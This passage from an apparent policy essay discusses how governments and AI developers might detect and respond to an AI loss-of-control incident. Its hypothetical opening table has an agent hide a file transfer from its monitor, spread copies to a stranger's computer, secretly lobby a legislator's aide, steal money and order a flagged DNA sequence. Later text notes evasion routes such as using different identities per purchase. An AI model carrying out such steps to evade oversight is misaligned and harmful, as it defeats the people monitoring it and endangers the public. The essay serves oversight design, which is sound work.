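| The agent hides a file transfer from the software that monitors it | Its developer | The developer decides whether this is serious enough to report to California |
| It starts a helper agent on a stranger's computer, using an open-weight model | The computer's owner | No provider holds the logs, and the owner may never look |
| The helper befriends a legislator's assistant by private message and argues, truthfully, against a safety law | The assistant | No law has been broken, and foreign-influence units look for public campaigns from abroad |
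| It breaks into a small accounting firm and steals money | The firm or its bank | Police receive one more fraud report |
| It registers a company and orders a DNA sequence that screening flags | The supplier | The FBI may receive a report about an unknown small company |

Suppose the chance of a plan like this is 1 in 100,000 before anyone sees a sign, and each sign is 10 times as likely if there is a plan as if there isn't. Someone who sees one sign should put the chance at about 1 in 10,000, which justifies little more than a routine check. Someone who sees four independent signs, and knows they belong together, should put it at about 1 in 11. If each watcher in the table sees only one sign, they could all respond sensibly and the plan could still go ahead.

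The private messages are the hardest part to detect, and governments have good reasons not to monitor them. The assistant is entitled to hear arguments against a law, and officials should not read private conversations to find persuasive ones. A rule that people must be told when they are talking to an AI would help only if the AI obeyed it. It is better to look for the payment that keeps the helper running, or for the stolen money.

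The first step involves a model that customers can't yet use. Most public attention goes to released models, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through customers' use. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Models improve so quickly that by the time the next summary arrives, a developer could be using much stronger agents than the last one described.

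Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also voluntarily took part in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies' own commitments are uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that Anthropic's framework for complying with the law contains nothing binding about internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

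EU law may not cover this step either, because the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubted that the law covers this, according to Stanciuc.

Reporting laws place the duty to report on the model's developer, who may never learn what someone else's copy of an open-weight model has done. Somani and colleagues point out that people can also modify such models with little oversight. A reporting system could get around this by accepting reports from victims, hosting companies and ordinary users, though they often wouldn't know which model was responsible.

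### Who could put the evidence together?

In the study for RAND, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want governments to track computing resources, consider compulsory incident reporting, and protect employees who report problems. Developers would write and practise plans for escalating warnings. In the imagined case, the developer would then know whom to call about the hidden transfer, but the plan alone would not ensure that anyone linked that call to the DNA order.

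Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council that would make such connections. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she argues that technical leaders from AI companies should meet American intelligence and security officials every week. They would discuss the most dangerous plausible explanation for recent signals and what to do if it were true. A classified assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more tests or convene an emergency response.

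This council would need no new agency or law, and it would have a person who has to decide, which most proposals lack. Its membership is less satisfactory, because a company's representative might have to argue that the company's own product was the explanation, and because the proposal doesn't mention banks, DNA suppliers or health agencies, which hold much of the evidence on weapons.

Bollinger and colleagues prefer an international monitor that is independent of AI developers and of any single government. It would be federated, so separate organisations could contribute without one country controlling them all. It would begin with public evidence, such as users' transcripts and internet records that show new servers, and national AI institutes would help it get data that isn't public. Philanthropic money could pay for it now, and they consider lasting funding from outside the industry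 the most useful single step.

Other countries would trust the federated monitor more easily than a council in Washington, but it would know less and have no power to stop anything. The study is also optimistic about how much the public can see. It says independent monitors can look for unexpected connections and copies of an AI without help from AI companies or security agencies, but rates the feasibility of finding them as low unless regulators provide access. The monitor would therefore work best as a second opinion that could notice patterns a company or government preferred not to announce.

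Neither proposal says much about how to stop an AI that is already out of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) covers this in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, but does not cover detection. He separates accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, from cases in which an AI works against human control. Accidents need circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading. A hostile AI would adapt to a fixed cut-off, so officials would need a series of increasingly drastic measures. These could range from isolating one system to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, electricity.

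He warns that even after an AI is stopped, dormant copies could survive on other machines, and the danger would return when people switched the networks back on. He also recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order one if they know it would be survivable.

Gruetzemacher thinks the response should work even if detection works poorly. That is plausible for a circuit breaker, which can react to a local measurement and reset quickly after a mistake. It is much less plausible for a national power cut, because officials would first need to know that a threat existed and was hostile. The five records in the imagined case don't show either of these things while they are kept separate.

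A bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Another would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one on incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

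Three stronger bills were under discussion in early December. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Such a regulator could demand a developer's logs, but it would not automatically see bank reports, flagged DNA orders or outbreaks.

### The case against a central monitor

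A body that combined all these records would hold private information about a very large number of innocent people. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Defense Department began a similar programme, Total Information Awareness, to search many databases for signs of terrorism. Congress cut off its funding in 2003, largely over privacy.

A bank and a DNA supplier could check for shared customers without pooling their data. Each would turn customers' details into coded values and compare only the codes, much as SecureDNA proposes to connect split orders. They would reveal a record only if the codes matched and an official had legal grounds to see it. This would protect most customers' privacy, but an AI could avoid a match by using a different name and card for each purchase.

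Combining records also creates new false alarms. If a monitor compared 10,000 flagged payments with 10,000 flagged orders, it would have 100 million possible pairs. If one in a million unrelated pairs shared a detail such as an address, it would find 100 false links. Analysts would have to check each one, and most of the links would involve real people.

Experience with terrorism suggests that this is a practical problem. In 2012, a US Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of reports from "fusion centres", which combine information from local police and federal agencies. It found that none had uncovered a terrorist threat and that some might have violated privacy rules. The Department of Homeland Security called the findings outdated and misleading. There were very few terrorist plots to find, so the lack of successes is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, but takeover attempts would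 be even rarer.

The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to settle. A monitor that publishes everything tells a misaligned AI what to avoid, and Anthropic says that some safety evidence could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to seize control, so an evaluator's private verdict can't rest on an accepted test, and outsiders need to see the evidence to develop one.

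For its heavily redacted November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers couldn't check the missing evidence, but they could see which conclusions depended on it. A monitor that has to keep some evidence secret could do the same for its warnings, and could release the details of old cases once they no longer helped anyone evade detection.
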